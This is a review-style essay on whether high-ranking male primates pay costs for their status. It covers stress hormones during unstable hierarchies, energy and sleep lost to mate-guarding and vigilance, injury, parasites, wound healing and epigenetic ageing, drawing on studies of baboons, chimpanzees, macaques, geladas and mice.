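Bergman and colleagues also found that males had raised glucocorticoids in the month after they joined a new group, and that levels rose temporarily when a male began guarding a fertile female. An immigrant who becomes alpha is likely to do both, so some of the extra strain on high-ranking males may have come from changing groups and guarding females rather than from the threat to their rank. Three upheavals are too few to separate these causes.

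*Stress, social behaviour, and secondary sexual traits in a male primate* (Setchell, Smith and colleagues, 2010) draws on 317 fecal samples collected from 16 adult male mandrills over 13 months, in and out of the mating season. Gesquiere reports that the relationship between rank and glucocorticoids also depended on stability in mandrills. However, when the chacma and mandrill teams analyzed stable and unstable periods separately, only one found a statistically significant link with rank. Gesquiere suggests that sample size may explain the difference. The evidence that the relationship changes between periods is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much high and low ranks differ within either period.

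*Social correlates of variation in urinary cortisol in wild male bonobos* (Surbeck, 2012) concludes from work on baboons and mandrills that the usual difference in cortisol between ranks may disappear or reverse when the hierarchy is unstable.

### Less fighting but more stress at Taï

The Max Planck Society's *Social insecurity also stresses chimpanzees* reports that all male chimpanzees in the Taï forest had higher cortisol when ranks were unstable, although they were less aggressive than in stable periods. Extra fighting therefore does not explain their higher cortisol.

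The researchers normally counted the week before and the week after a rank change as unstable. They separated minor changes, in which two males swapped places, from major ones, which involved the alpha or at least three males. Minor changes had no detectable effect on cortisol. During major changes, cortisol was about 49% higher than in stable periods, and the rise did not vary significantly with a male's rank.

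Attacks made up 6% of aggressive acts in stable periods and 3% during major upheavals. But males directed a larger share of their aggression at higher-ranking animals. In one of the two groups, that share rose from 13% in stable periods to 35% in unstable ones. A male might therefore face fewer quarrels but be less able to predict how they would end. Anna Preis, the study's first author, attributes the high cortisol to this uncertainty. Roman Wittig, its senior author, suggests that the males held back to avoid injury and because they needed one another to defend their territory.

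Preis describes the same pattern for competition over females, but the study's figures do not support this well. Males were more aggressive when females with full sexual swellings were present. The rise in males' cortisol around females close to conceiving was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096). The evidence for stress without extra fighting therefore comes from contests over rank, and mostly from one group, where a single upheaval lasted almost five months.

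### What one fight does

Monthly averages cannot show how much a particular fight contributes to a male's hormone levels. Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2015), in *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees*, measured this directly in nine adult males of the Sonso community in Uganda's Budongo Forest. Observers waited for a male to fight or settle down for a long rest, then followed him for six hours and collected as much of his urine as they could.

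Glucocorticoids take a few hours to appear in urine, so samples from the first 135 minutes after an event mainly reflected a male's state before it, and samples from about 135 to 270 minutes reflected the event. Wittig and colleagues divided the later level by the earlier one. Glucocorticoids normally decline over the day, so this ratio should be below 100% for a male who has done nothing stressful.

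Males averaged 85% across 10 measurements after rest and 112% across 14 after fights. Aggressors averaged 107% and victims 113%, but only four of the 14 post-fight measurements came from aggressors, which is too few to show whether attacking or being attacked is worse.

Higher-ranking males responded more strongly to fights. Averaging the individual results that Wittig and colleagues list gives 124% after fights and about 80% after rests for males ranked first to fourth, and 96% and 88% for those ranked fifth to ninth. These averages come from very few events, and individual results varied widely. The alpha's figures after three fights were 82%, 123% and 170%. If the difference between ranks is real, each fight strains a high-ranking male more, so an upheaval could strain him more even if every male fought equally often.

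Wittig and colleagues suspect a psychological cause, because neither fight length nor physical contact had a clear effect. This evidence is weak because every fight lasted between one and three minutes, which left little variation to test, and their statistical model of contact was unstable.

### Testosterone and the challenge hypothesis

Upheavals may also affect testosterone, which supports muscle, sperm production and aggression. The best-known account of how this might happen is the challenge hypothesis, which biologists developed to explain differences between bird species. High testosterone reduces the care a father gives his young and can shorten his life. According to the hypothesis, males' testosterone therefore stays at the level required for ordinary breeding and rises well above it only when they face rivals over mates.

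Applied to a dominance hierarchy, the hypothesis predicts that testosterone will have little to do with rank in stable periods. In unstable periods, high-ranking males should have more of it because they face more challenges. Gesquiere reports that Sapolsky's baboons fitted this prediction, but the Amboseli baboons did not. Higher-ranking males there had more testosterone in both stable and unstable months, and instability had no significant effect on it. Alphas had no more testosterone than betas, although they fought and guarded females more. Gesquiere suggests that the alphas' glucocorticoids may have held their testosterone down.

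*Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* (Pappano and Beehner, 2014) argues that researchers have applied the hypothesis too broadly. It compares species, so it does not predict which individual will respond to a given fight, or whether winning and losing have different effects. Many studies also rely on seasonal rises in testosterone, which may have little to do with rivals. For example, male blue tits have much more testosterone in the breeding season, but it did not rise further when experimenters simulated an intruder in their territory.

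Pappano and Beehner tested the idea on geladas, grassland monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands. A gelada leader lives with a group of females and fathers most of their young. Bachelors live apart and can mate only by overthrowing a leader or joining his group as subordinates. Most takeovers happen between February and June. The researchers measured testosterone in 2,730 fecal samples collected from 133 males over six years.

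Leaders had more testosterone than bachelors over the year as a whole, but bachelors had more during the takeover season. Leaders' testosterone thus did not rise before the months when they were most likely to lose their position. When a takeover happened, testosterone rose in both challengers and leaders. The timing may reflect food as well as strategy, because most contests occur at the end of the dry season, when there is least to eat. A leader may not eat enough then to sustain high testosterone for months. If so, the hormonal burden of an unstable season falls first on the males seeking high rank, and on the leader when one of them attacks.

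### Regrouping mice

Field studies can't easily show that instability causes stress. A food shortage could both raise hormone levels and provoke quarrels, or an already agitated male could start the upheaval. An experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities by breaking up stable groups.

For *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles* (2025), Milewski, Lee and colleagues housed male laboratory mice in 65 groups of four, and every group formed a clear hierarchy. After a week, rank made no significant difference to corticosterone, the main glucocorticoid in mice. Median levels were 87 nanograms per millilitre of blood in alphas, 72 in third-ranked mice and 82 in the lowest-ranked.

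Three days later, the researchers split up 52 of the groups and housed unfamiliar mice of equal rank together, with four former alphas in one cage, four former betas in another, and so on. As a control, the remaining groups stayed together but moved to new cages. All the new groups had a clear hierarchy within 70 minutes. One of the four former alphas could keep his position while the others fell, and one of four bottom-ranked mice could rise to the top.

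At 70 minutes, corticosterone had risen in all the mice, including the controls, so the new cage alone had some effect. It rose most in the former alphas, by 177 nanograms per millilitre more than in the controls for those who stayed dominant and 138 more for those who lost rank. These differences are large, since the median level before regrouping was 89. The gap between the two groups of former alphas was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that losing rank was more stressful than keeping it. Former third- and fourth-ranked mice did not differ significantly from the controls, whether they gained rank or stayed subordinate.

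More fighting does not seem to explain the alphas' response. Groups of former alphas had a median of 24 fights in the 70 minutes, compared with 23 in groups of third-ranked mice and 18 in groups of bottom-ranked ones. The alphas started fighting sooner, however.

The experiment provides good evidence that meeting strange rivals causes a stress response in former alphas, because the controls had the same food and housing. It provides weaker evidence that having been dominant makes the response larger. Milewski and colleagues did not assign the original ranks, and the kind of mouse that becomes alpha may react more strongly to any stranger. Former alphas also met only other former alphas, so the effect of their own history can't be separated from the effect of their opponents' strength. Putting one former alpha with three former subordinates would help to separate the two effects.

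Milder, longer-lasting instability had a different effect in another mouse study. Varholick, Pontiggia and colleagues (2019), in *Social dominance hierarchy type and rank contribute to phenotypic variation*, tested 53 cages of three mice once a week for three weeks by making cage-mates compete in a narrow tube. The rank order kept shifting in 27 cages. Females of any rank in these cages had more glucocorticoid breakdown products in their droppings than females in cages with a fixed order. Males showed no significant difference.

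Mouse experiments can show that disturbing a hierarchy is enough to set off a stress response, and how that response begins, but they are a poor guide to how much upheavals harm a primate. The regrouped mice settled their ranks within about an hour, and their corticosterone was back to its earlier level at the 25-hour measurement, while males in one Taï group struggled for months. The mice were also strangers in a small cage, with no allies, no females to compete for and nowhere to go. A hormone surge that lasts less than a day may do little harm unless it happens often, and the experiment involved only one regrouping.

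McCowan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers moved female long-tailed macaques between small groups, forcing some of them to change rank. Females whose rank changed had more disease in their coronary arteries, whether they had moved up or down.

### Uncertain ranks

An animal's position can be insecure even if its rank never changes. McCowan and colleagues use chains of wins to infer missing ranks, and they use the same chains to score each animal's dominance certainty. This score measures how clearly one animal in a pair outranks the other, averaged across all of an animal's relationships. Low certainty implies that the animal's rank is more likely to change later.

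In large captive groups of rhesus macaques, animals with less certain positions had more diarrhoea, more cortisol in their hair and higher levels of a blood protein that indicates inflammation, though some of these links held for only one sex. Males with uncertain positions also had worse readings for cytokines, another set of inflammatory signals, but only if they were high-ranking. McCowan and colleagues' explanation is that an uncertain position threatens a high-ranking male but gives a low-ranking one a chance to rise. Females showed no such pattern, probably because they inherit their rank.

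Unlike a count of rank changes, this measure could detect some of the pressure on an alpha whose position is in doubt but who has not yet lost it. But the direction of cause is unclear. A high-ranking male who falls ill may start to lose to males he used to beat, which would make his rank uncertain.

### Whether the top bears more of the cost

Instability probably raises stress hormones in most members of a group, and raises them further in the top-ranking animals when the alpha position is at stake. The general rise is better established. Researchers found it in chacma baboons, Amboseli baboons and Taï chimpanzees, although they defined instability in different ways. In Muller and colleagues' 20-year study of Kanyawara chimpanzees, however, the lowest-ranking males showed no response to instability.

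The evidence for an additional rise at the top comes largely from struggles over the highest positions. Males overthrew an alpha in Sapolsky's olive baboons, and the mandrill and chacma studies defined instability by changes at or near the top. At Amboseli, a month counted as unstable even if only the third- and fourth-ranked males had swapped places. Such swaps might hardly affect the alpha, so including them could hide a stronger response to takeovers. Gesquiere's team could check this by repeating the analysis and counting only months in which the alpha changed as unstable.

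The Taï results fit this explanation less well, because the alpha changed twice in one group and cortisol rose in males of all ranks. But each group had only five males, and one change of alpha was followed by rank changes among all of them. In a group that small, a fight over the alpha position may matter nearly as much to the lowest-ranking male as to the alpha.

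## Energy and sleep lost in holding the top position

Alpha baboons at Amboseli had high glucocorticoids even when the hierarchy was stable. In 2011, Gesquiere attributed this to the energy they spent rather than to worry about their rivals. But glucocorticoids rise both when a baboon has fled from a rival and when it has eaten too little, so glucocorticoid levels alone could not show which was the cause. The team later measured a second hormone, T3.

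### Telling an energy shortage from social stress

Glucocorticoids and energy use are also linked across species. *Corticosterone Concentration Varies With Metabolic Rate in Vertebrates* (Wisnionski, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared 160 species of reptiles, birds and mammals and found more corticosterone in those that use more energy per gram of body mass. But a comparison of species can't explain why one baboon differs from another.

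T3 controls how fast the body uses energy. When an animal eats less than it needs, its T3 falls and its metabolism slows, so its reserves last longer. A threat from a rival doesn't create this need to save energy, so T3 should stay about the same.

Gesquiere, Pugh and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation of energetic condition in wild baboons using fecal thyroid hormone determination*, showed that the breakdown products of thyroid hormone in baboon droppings can be used to measure energy shortage. As expected of such a measure, levels were lower in the dry season, when food is scarce, and in pregnant and nursing females, who have to feed their young as well as themselves.

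Each hormone can be high or low, which gives four combinations. In the table, these terms mean higher or lower than in other males living under the same conditions, because no fixed threshold separates high from low.

| T3 | Glucocorticoids | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The male has enough energy and is under little stress |
| High | High | He is under social stress, or is working hard but has enough energy to do so |
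| Low | High | He is short of energy, and may be under social stress as well |
| Low | Low | His body is saving energy without a stress response, perhaps in a mild shortage |

Low levels of both hormones are the hardest to interpret, because an adrenal response that has weakened after long stress could also produce them.

The method assumes that social stress does not affect T3, which is only roughly true. *Reinterpreting patterns of variation in human thyroid function* includes psychological and social stress among the conditions that alter thyroid function in humans and other animals. Chronic stress and inflammation can suppress the thyroid system, as fasting does, while cold or exercise can stimulate it. A male with low T3 and high glucocorticoids is therefore probably short of energy, but a long infection or months of harassment might produce the same readings.

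### The hormones of alpha baboons

Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, measured both hormones in droppings from 204 adult males in Amboseli over 14 years. AZoLifeSciences' *The Cost of Being King* (2025) reports that the study used more than 4,500 samples, about 22 per male, and that its statistical models accounted for age, group size, hierarchy stability, rainfall, temperature and season.

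Alphas had lower T3 and higher glucocorticoids than males of other ranks, which suggests that they were short of energy. Their glucocorticoids were 6% higher, according to Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons*, a news release from the university where several of the researchers work. This difference is small compared with the gap of about 64% between the top and bottom of the hierarchy among the Kanyawara chimpanzees. The result agrees with the 2011 study but does not independently replicate it, because both studies used the same population and probably some of the same animals.

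The low T3 shows that an alpha's body has slowed its use of energy, which could happen because he eats less, moves more, or both. Duke Today takes it to mean that alphas burn more calories than they eat, but T3 measures neither quantity. An alpha whose metabolism has slowed enough might once again burn only as many calories as he eats, with less energy left for repairing tissue or fighting infection. In BBC Wildlife's *Alpha baboons*, Gesquiere similarly suggests that alphas have less energy to maintain their bodies. This might help explain why alpha males appear older than their years in *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*.

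Low-ranking males had higher T3 than the high-ranking males below the alpha, but similar glucocorticoids. Gesquiere and colleagues infer that low-ranking males face less energetic strain but more social stress. Less energetic strain should lower their glucocorticoids, so something else must be keeping them up, probably harassment by dominant males.

That inference is reasonable but indirect, because both hormones also respond to things other than social stress. It replaces the team's 2011 suggestion that low-ranking males had less to eat, which is unlikely because those males had higher T3.

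### Following a female

Mate-guarding interferes with feeding because the female decides where the pair goes. A male baboon may follow her for days. If she walks away when he has started to dig up or prise open food, he has to abandon it or risk losing her to a rival. Susan Alberts, one of the study's senior researchers, told Duke Today that guarding males are "constantly interrupted". They also have to watch for other males and chase some of them off.

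The disruption is probably greater for some males than for others. Ray and Sapolsky studied how intensely male olive baboons engaged in consortships, which they measured partly by how much a male's feeding fell while he was with a female. Two males who guard for the same number of hours may therefore lose different amounts of food.

Aggression in the Amboseli males was not related to either hormone, although BBC Wildlife reports that the researchers had expected fighting to be as taxing as guarding. Alberts suggests that quarrels may be too brief or too mild to have a lasting effect, since an established alpha can often drive a rival away with a look. Aggression mattered more among the Kanyawara chimpanzees, perhaps because the males displayed so often.

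Gesquiere and colleagues conclude that guarding partly explains the energetic cost of high status. Males who guarded more had higher glucocorticoids. The news site ZME Science reports that they also had higher T3, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Duke Today says that T3 "directly correlated" with guarding, though a reader might take this to mean that guarding lowered it.

An invented example shows why it matters whether guarding goes with lower or higher T3. Alphas' T3 is 10 units below other males', and alphas guard for five more days a month. If each day of guarding lowers T3 by one unit, guarding accounts for 5 of the 10 units. But if each day goes with a T3 level one unit higher, alphas would be 15 units below the others if all males guarded equally. The difference in guarding would then make the alphas' energy shortage look smaller than it is, so it couldn't explain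 the shortage.

If ZME Science describes the result correctly, guarding females can help explain alphas' high glucocorticoids but not their low T3. Males who guard a lot have high levels of both hormones, which suggests social stress, or hard work by males with energy to spare, rather than an energy shortage. According to ZME Science, the researchers' explanation is that only males in good condition can sustain guarding. A male who is running low on energy may stop guarding a female before his T3 falls far.

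Thyroid hormones might also rise to support the effort of mating. *Reinterpreting patterns of variation in human thyroid function* describes such a rise in male California sea lions during the breeding season. A third possibility is that a male's energy shortage doesn't show up in his droppings until after he has stopped guarding. Comparing the same male before, during and after a consortship would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, guarding remains a plausible but unproven cause of alphas' energy shortage.

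### When missed meals do not leave a male short of energy

Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014), in *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, followed male long-tailed macaques in three wild groups in Indonesia's Gunung Leuser National Park through two mating periods. They measured the males' urinary C-peptide, a fragment released when the body makes insulin. Levels tend to be high in animals that are eating well and low in animals short of energy. Males fed less while guarding mates, but their C-peptide levels gave no sign that they were in worse energetic condition.

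A male who misses meals can stay in energy balance if he moves less or eats more on other days, so interrupted feeding alone is weak evidence of an energy shortage. The baboon studies have the advantage of also measuring a hormone, but they used T3 rather than C-peptide, so part of the difference between the species may come from the method.

Alpha long-tailed macaques also guard fertile females less than the commonly used priority-of-access model predicts. In this model, males get access to fertile females in order of rank. If one female is fertile, the alpha guards her; if two are fertile on the same day, the beta guards the second. In a month with one fertile female on 15 days and two on another 5, the alpha should guard for 20 days and the beta for 5. An alpha who guards for only 12 of those 20 days spends less energy than the model implies, but he leaves other males more chances to mate.

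Higham and colleagues found that male rhesus macaques, by contrast, draw down their body reserves over a mating season. Seasonality may explain why they differ from long-tailed macaques. Rhesus females are fertile in the same few months, so a male who stops to feed may miss many of the year's chances to mate. He can build up reserves beforehand and recover afterwards. Long-tailed macaques breed less seasonally, so a male who let himself run down would have no long break in which to recover.

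A male that loses weight during a mating season may suffer no lasting harm if he regains it before the next one. An alpha baboon may be worse off, even with a smaller daily energy deficit, because baboons can breed at any time of year and he gets no regular period of rest.

### Rest in a baboon troop

An alpha may also lose sleep. In January 2026, Current Biology published two studies of rank and sleep in wild primates, one on baboons and the other on chimpanzees.

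Fele, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant baboons experience more interrupted and less rest at night*, put tracking collars on members of one chacma baboon troop in South Africa. An accelerometer in each collar recorded movement 40 times a second, and the researchers counted a baboon as resting when it was not moving. This measures sleep only indirectly, because an animal can lie awake without moving. On average, the baboons rested for 9.0 hours a night and were active for 1.4.

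The researchers described each night with two probabilities. One is the chance *r* that a resting baboon is still resting a second later, and the other is the chance *a* that an active baboon is still active a second later. Over a long night, a baboon must stop resting about as often as it starts. If *s* is the share of the night it spends at rest, then *s*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*), which gives:

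*s* = (1 − *a*) / [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)]

Small changes in these probabilities can noticeably change how long a baboon rests. With invented values of 0.999 for *r* and 0.994 for *a*, a baboon rests for 86% of the night. If *r* drops to 0.998, the baboon rests for 75% of the night, over an hour less in a ten-hour night.

More dominant baboons were less likely to stay at rest and more likely to stay active once they had moved. The model predicted about 6 hours of rest for the most dominant animal and about 8.5 for the most subordinate. Both figures are below the troop's average of 9.0 hours, so the size of the difference is less reliable than its direction. The predictions may apply to particular conditions, such as a fixed number of companions at rest, rather than to a typical night.

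Fele and colleagues suggest that dominant baboons rest badly because they have more neighbours. High-ranking animals were at the centre of the troop by day, and pairs that stayed close by day tended to start and stop moving at similar times at night. Dominant baboons also tended to make these changes first, and others followed. If the troop keeps the same arrangement at night, a baboon in the middle will wake others and be woken by them more often. The researchers did not observe sleeping positions directly, so this part of the explanation remains a proposal. Earlier work found that olive baboons slept less when more of the group shared their tree, which supports the proposal.

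High-ranking animals may also lose sleep because they are more alert. In a small study of captive geladas, the highest-ranking females and juveniles slept less, and the researchers thought these animals were more watchful. In an earlier experiment, dominant laboratory mice also had more broken sleep, but the researchers could not identify the reason.

Under either explanation, the lost rest may be harmless. Disturbed sleep can weaken the immune system and impair decisions, but some wild animals sleep very little for long periods with no obvious ill effects. Dominant baboons may need less sleep than others, or every baboon in the troop may get more than it needs. A place in the middle of the troop may also provide warmth and protection from predators. The researchers could not observe any protection because the troop lived in an area without predators.

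### Sleep in male chimpanzees

In *Rank and social context influence sleep in wild chimpanzees*, Hozer, Ahabwe and colleagues (2026) filmed chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest with a remote-controlled infrared camera. High-ranking males generally had shorter, more fragmented sleep than subordinate males. Rank had little effect on females' sleep.

Having more neighbours cannot easily explain these results. Chimpanzees that nested in a group went to bed later and got up earlier than those that nested alone, yet they slept longer overall and woke less often, so company seems to have improved their sleep once they were in their nests. High-ranking males may be an exception. The Université de Neuchâtel (2025), announcing the study, describes dominant males as sleeping very little when other males are present. This fits wariness of rivals better than ordinary disturbance, since a neighbour's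 noise should wake subordinates too.

Chimpanzees also slept less when sexually active females were present. They built their nests later, woke earlier and had more fragmented sleep. A high-ranking male might therefore lose sleep because he is watching his rivals, pursuing a female, or both.

The Université de Neuchâtel's announcement leaves open whether dominant males suffer mentally or physically from their short nights. They might make up for them with naps or deeper sleep. Ashbury, Lamarque and colleagues (2025) found that wild orangutans napped the next day to compensate for lost sleep at night, and napped more often when their naps were short. But orangutans spend much of their time alone, and a male chimpanzee with rivals nearby may find it harder to nap. To show that dominant males sleep less in total, a study of rank and sleep needs to cover the full 24 hours.

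### The cost of rank and the cost of mating

An alpha male can lose energy and sleep by defending his position or by using it to mate. Researchers often group these losses together as effects of high rank. If most of the loss comes from mating, he could avoid much of it and keep his rank by guarding fewer females, but that wouldn't help much if most of it comes from defending his position, which he would have to do even when there was no female to guard.

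The evidence is clearest for chimpanzees. At Kanyawara, high-ranking males had raised glucocorticoid levels even in stable periods when no fertile female was present, so mating effort cannot be the only cause. Hozer and colleagues' sleep data could be used for a similar test that compares high- and low-ranking males only on nights without sexually active females.

In baboons, mating effort probably accounts for more of the cost. Mate guarding was related to glucocorticoids at Amboseli, as it was in the chacma baboons that Bergman and colleagues studied. But if guarding is associated with higher T3, something else must explain why alphas have low T3. Aggression was not related to either hormone, so fights seem an unlikely cause. Vigilance, poor sleep, or meals missed over many months might contribute, and a count of fights would not measure any of these. The Amboseli team could test whether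 rank itself has an energetic cost by comparing alphas with other males in months when no female in the group was fertile.

The baboon sleep study provides some evidence that high-ranking animals lose sleep even without mating effort. All but two of the collared baboons were females, which do not guard mates, so guarding is unlikely to explain the whole relationship between rank and rest. Mating could still have affected individual animals. The alpha male and the second-ranked female had the most closely matched nights of any pair, probably because she ovulated during the study and he stayed near her. Adult male chacma baboons normally outrank females, so two males at the top could also have strongly influenced the prediction of 6 hours for the most dominant animal.

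The energy an alpha uses on mating has to be weighed against the offspring he may gain. If he loses weight while guarding a female, he may father her infant, but if he lies awake watching his rivals, he gains only the chance to remain alpha. He also has some choice about how much energy to put into mating. *Costs of and Investment in Mate-Guarding in Wild Long-Tailed Macaques (Macaca fascicularis)* (Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues, 2014) reports that males in groups with several males tend to guard high-ranking females, females who have already given birth and females with whom they have strong bonds. An alpha who is short of energy may be able to ignore a less promising female without giving up his rank.

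## Injury, disease and ageing in dominant animals

An alpha who has gone short of food or sleep can recover when the demands on him ease. Wounds, infections and faster ageing may harm him for longer. They may also shorten his life, which could cancel out the reproductive advantage of high rank.

### Wounds and rank

From 1982 to 2009, observers at Amboseli recorded the injuries and illnesses they noticed in adult male baboons. *Social status predicts wound healing in wild baboons* (Archie, Altmann and Alberts, 2012) used these records to compare males of different ranks. The counts in its *Supporting Information* add up to 633 cases, mostly injuries, in about 800 male-years of observation, or about 0.8 cases per male each year.

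The Daily Herald reports that middle-ranking males, not alphas, had the most injuries. This may be because they have close rivals both above and below them. Alphas' wounds were slightly larger on average, at 4.8 cm compared with 3.8 cm for other high-ranking males and 3.9 cm for low-ranking ones, but chance could explain the difference. Injuries impaired movement in 43% to 47% of cases, regardless of rank.

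Injury rates at Amboseli are probably higher than the records indicate. Taniguchi and Matsumoto-Oda (2018), in *Wound healing in wild male baboons*, watched seven adult male olive baboons in Kenya every day for a year and counted about one wound per male each month, about 15 times the Amboseli rate. Olive baboons may fight more, but the Amboseli observers visited each group only several times a week, and Archie acknowledges that they probably missed many mild injuries. The Amboseli records therefore would not show whether alphas get many small cuts.

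Archie, Altmann and Alberts (2014) found in *Costs of reproduction in a long-lived female primate* that low-ranking and older female baboons have more injuries.

Pavez-Fox, Kimock and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate*, analysed ten years of records on free-living rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago. This Puerto Rican island has no predators, and most wounds there come from other macaques. Injured animals were nearly three times as likely to die in the next two months as uninjured ones. Among males, the extra deaths came mainly from severe injuries, such as broken bones or exposed organs.

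In this population, high-ranking males had fewer injuries than low-ranking males when young, but more when old. The researchers used the time a male had spent in his group as a stand-in for rank, because male rhesus macaques rise mainly by waiting their turn. Old males with high rank might be injured more because they have a position to defend and less strength to defend it with.

Age could distort studies of other species too. *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees* reports that male chimpanzees are increasingly likely to have injuries as they age, until their mid-thirties. If a study compared ranks without accounting for age, an effect of age could therefore look like an effect of rank.

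### Losing the top position

An alpha may be in most danger when another male deposes him. White-faced capuchins are Central American monkeys whose males compete intensely to become alpha. In *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins*, Chapoy, Alvarez-Garita and colleagues (2025) note that these contests can severely injure or kill the males involved. Males in the same group rarely fight once the hierarchy settles. Chapoy and colleagues recorded five changes of alpha in five groups between January 2021 and May 2024.

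Contests for high rank can also end in expulsion from the group, but Chapoy and colleagues do not say how often a deposed alpha is driven out, wounded or killed. Such rates are hard to establish because males often leave. Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020), in *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, followed 277 adult males at Amboseli. Observers knew that 41 had died, but another 107 disappeared and could have died or joined another group. None of the 265 females in the study disappeared in this way.

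The injury records have the same gap. Only three of the 633 cases ended in a known death. Another 17 had no follow-up after the first observation, sometimes because the male had gone missing, and 88 had not healed when observers last saw the animal. These cases could include defeated alphas who left their groups and later died of their wounds.

### Hormones and immunity

High rank might also make a male more vulnerable to disease. In *The costs of dominance*, Muehlenbein and Watts (2010) explain how the hormones involved in competition could weaken his immune defences. Testosterone directs energy to muscle, which leaves less for the immune system. It also reduces antibody and cytokine production, and may weaken the immune response that clears worms from the gut. Glucocorticoids inhibit inflammation and slow the multiplication of white blood cells. Some of the evidence is experimental; for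 example, tapeworms produced more eggs in mice given testosterone.

Dominant males may be healthy despite this trade-off. Some biologists argue that only a male with strong natural resistance to disease can sustain high testosterone. If so, a dominant male may carry more parasites than his subordinates because he tolerates them better.

Muehlenbein and Watts looked for signs of the trade-off in 67 fecal samples from 22 adult male chimpanzees at Ngogo, collected between July and September 2002. They measured testosterone and cortisol and counted the species of gut parasite in each sample. Higher-ranking males had more testosterone (*p* = 0.032) but not more cortisol. They also carried more species of worm, with a correlation of 0.63 after allowing for age. For protozoa, which are single-celled parasites, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. In a larger set of 100 samples that included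 adolescents, males with more testosterone or more cortisol had more parasite species.

The study included only 22 animals, so a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.85. The average male carried 2.5 species of worm, so one extra species in a few males could change the result noticeably. The findings also depend on the method of analysis. In a model that used every sample separately, the link between rank and worms was barely significant (*p* = 0.034) and the link between rank and protozoa just missed significance (*p* = 0.051), so the apparent difference between the two kinds of parasite largely disappears. When the researchers sorted males into high, medium and low ranks, the link with worms also missed significance (*p* = 0.058).

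The study also cannot show that high rank weakened anyone's immune system. A dominant male mates more, so he may simply be exposed to more parasites. The number of parasite species he carries does not show how heavy his infections are or whether they make him ill. Muehlenbein and Watts suggest that such costs may limit how long an alpha keeps his position, but they could not test this because the males had no major rank challenges during the three months of sampling. They say their sample is too small for definitive conclusions and recommend sampling year-round, including during and after rank reversals.

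Other primate studies have mixed results. Muehlenbein and Watts cite earlier work in which high-ranking male baboons at Amboseli had more worm infections than low-ranking ones, but a study of olive baboons found no relationship. In other work, low-ranking olive baboons had more lice and fewer of one type of white blood cell, and low-ranking male long-tailed macaques were more likely to catch a virus.

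### Faster healing in alphas

In the Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *social status predicts wound healing in males*, Archie and colleagues found that high-ranking male baboons fell ill less often and recovered faster than low-ranking males, and that alphas healed faster even than other high-ranking males. The Daily Herald gives healing times of about 25 days for high-ranking males and 31 days for low-ranking ones. Alphas have high levels of testosterone and glucocorticoids, so they would be expected to heal slowly if these hormones suppress the immune system.

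The researchers measured the difference with a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two animals are to heal at a given moment if neither has healed yet. The ratio between the top and bottom of the hierarchy was 2.67 after allowing for age, group size and type of injury or illness. The ratio looks much larger than a six-day difference partly because it compares the two extremes of the hierarchy. Older males healed more slowly when the researchers considered age alone, but age made no significant difference once they accounted for rank too.

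Archie checked several ways this result could be misleading. Observers did not update the records of high-ranking males more often, and males of different ranks had wounds of similar size on the same parts of the body. The healing times are still approximate because, after 1991, observers updated each record only about every 14 days on average, which is longer than the six-day difference in healing time. Averaging hundreds of cases can still reveal a difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

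It is also unclear whether high rank itself speeds up healing, because a male in good condition may both win fights and heal quickly. *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* cites evidence that supports this explanation, since differences in gene activity between high- and low-ranking males at Amboseli tend to appear before males reach high rank. Comparing the same male's healing before and after he rises in rank would be a better test.

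The healing and parasite results may both be right, because they concern different parts of the immune system. The healing analysis is mainly evidence about wounds, since only 19 of its 448 cases were illnesses. High-ranking males at Amboseli have more active inflammation genes. Inflammation helps repair wounds but might damage the body if it continued for years.

### Estimating age from DNA

Researchers can look for such long-term damage with an epigenetic clock, which estimates an animal's age from methyl groups, small chemical tags attached to its DNA. At some places in the DNA these tags become more common with age, and at others they become rarer. For their study of ageing, the Amboseli researchers measured methylation at 458,504 sites in 277 blood samples from 245 baboons. A statistical method that discards sites of little use then selected 573 of them. The clock adds up the methylation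 levels *m* at these sites, each multiplied by a weight *b*:

predicted age = *b*₀ + *b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + … + *b*₅₇₃*m*₅₇₃

The researchers predicted the age of each sample with weights calculated from all the others, so they never tested the clock on data used to build it. Half of the predictions for males were within 0.85 years of the true age, and half of those for females were within 1.6 years. The researchers then subtracted each animal's true age from its predicted age, so a positive result means that the baboon looks older than it is.

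The clock estimated alpha males to be 10.95 months older than they were, a difference equal to 11.5% of a male's expected adult lifespan at Amboseli. Across male ranks, each step up added about four weeks. Rank made no detectable difference in females, who inherit their positions. The difference for alphas is about as large as the clock's typical error for a male, so it is meaningful as an average but would not show that any particular alpha had aged fast.

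Researchers took blood from 14 males twice, and 13 of them had changed rank between samples. The males' ages as estimated by the clock were higher relative to their actual ages when they ranked higher (*p* = 0.011). One male rose from 18th place to first in 0.79 years, and his estimated age increased by 2.6 years over that time. Two others had lower estimated ages in their second sample than in their first, and both were among the males who had fallen furthest in rank.

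Those two males suggest that the effect can reverse, and in *The temporary cost of dominance*, a commentary on the study, Ryan and Kuzawa (2021) argue that it therefore seems to be temporary. The body can repair some damage, but ordinary ageing does not reverse when a male falls in rank. Ryan and Kuzawa suggest that the clock may partly measure the current state of the immune system, because the DNA came from immune cells in the blood and male baboons' immune function changes with their rank.

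Muscle may also contribute. Males who were heavy for their age and length had a higher apparent age, and these baboons have so little fat that extra weight is mostly muscle. Rank still predicted apparent age after the researchers adjusted for build, so muscle is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, among the 14 males sampled twice, the link between changes in rank and apparent age was no longer significant after a similar adjustment (*p* = 0.167).

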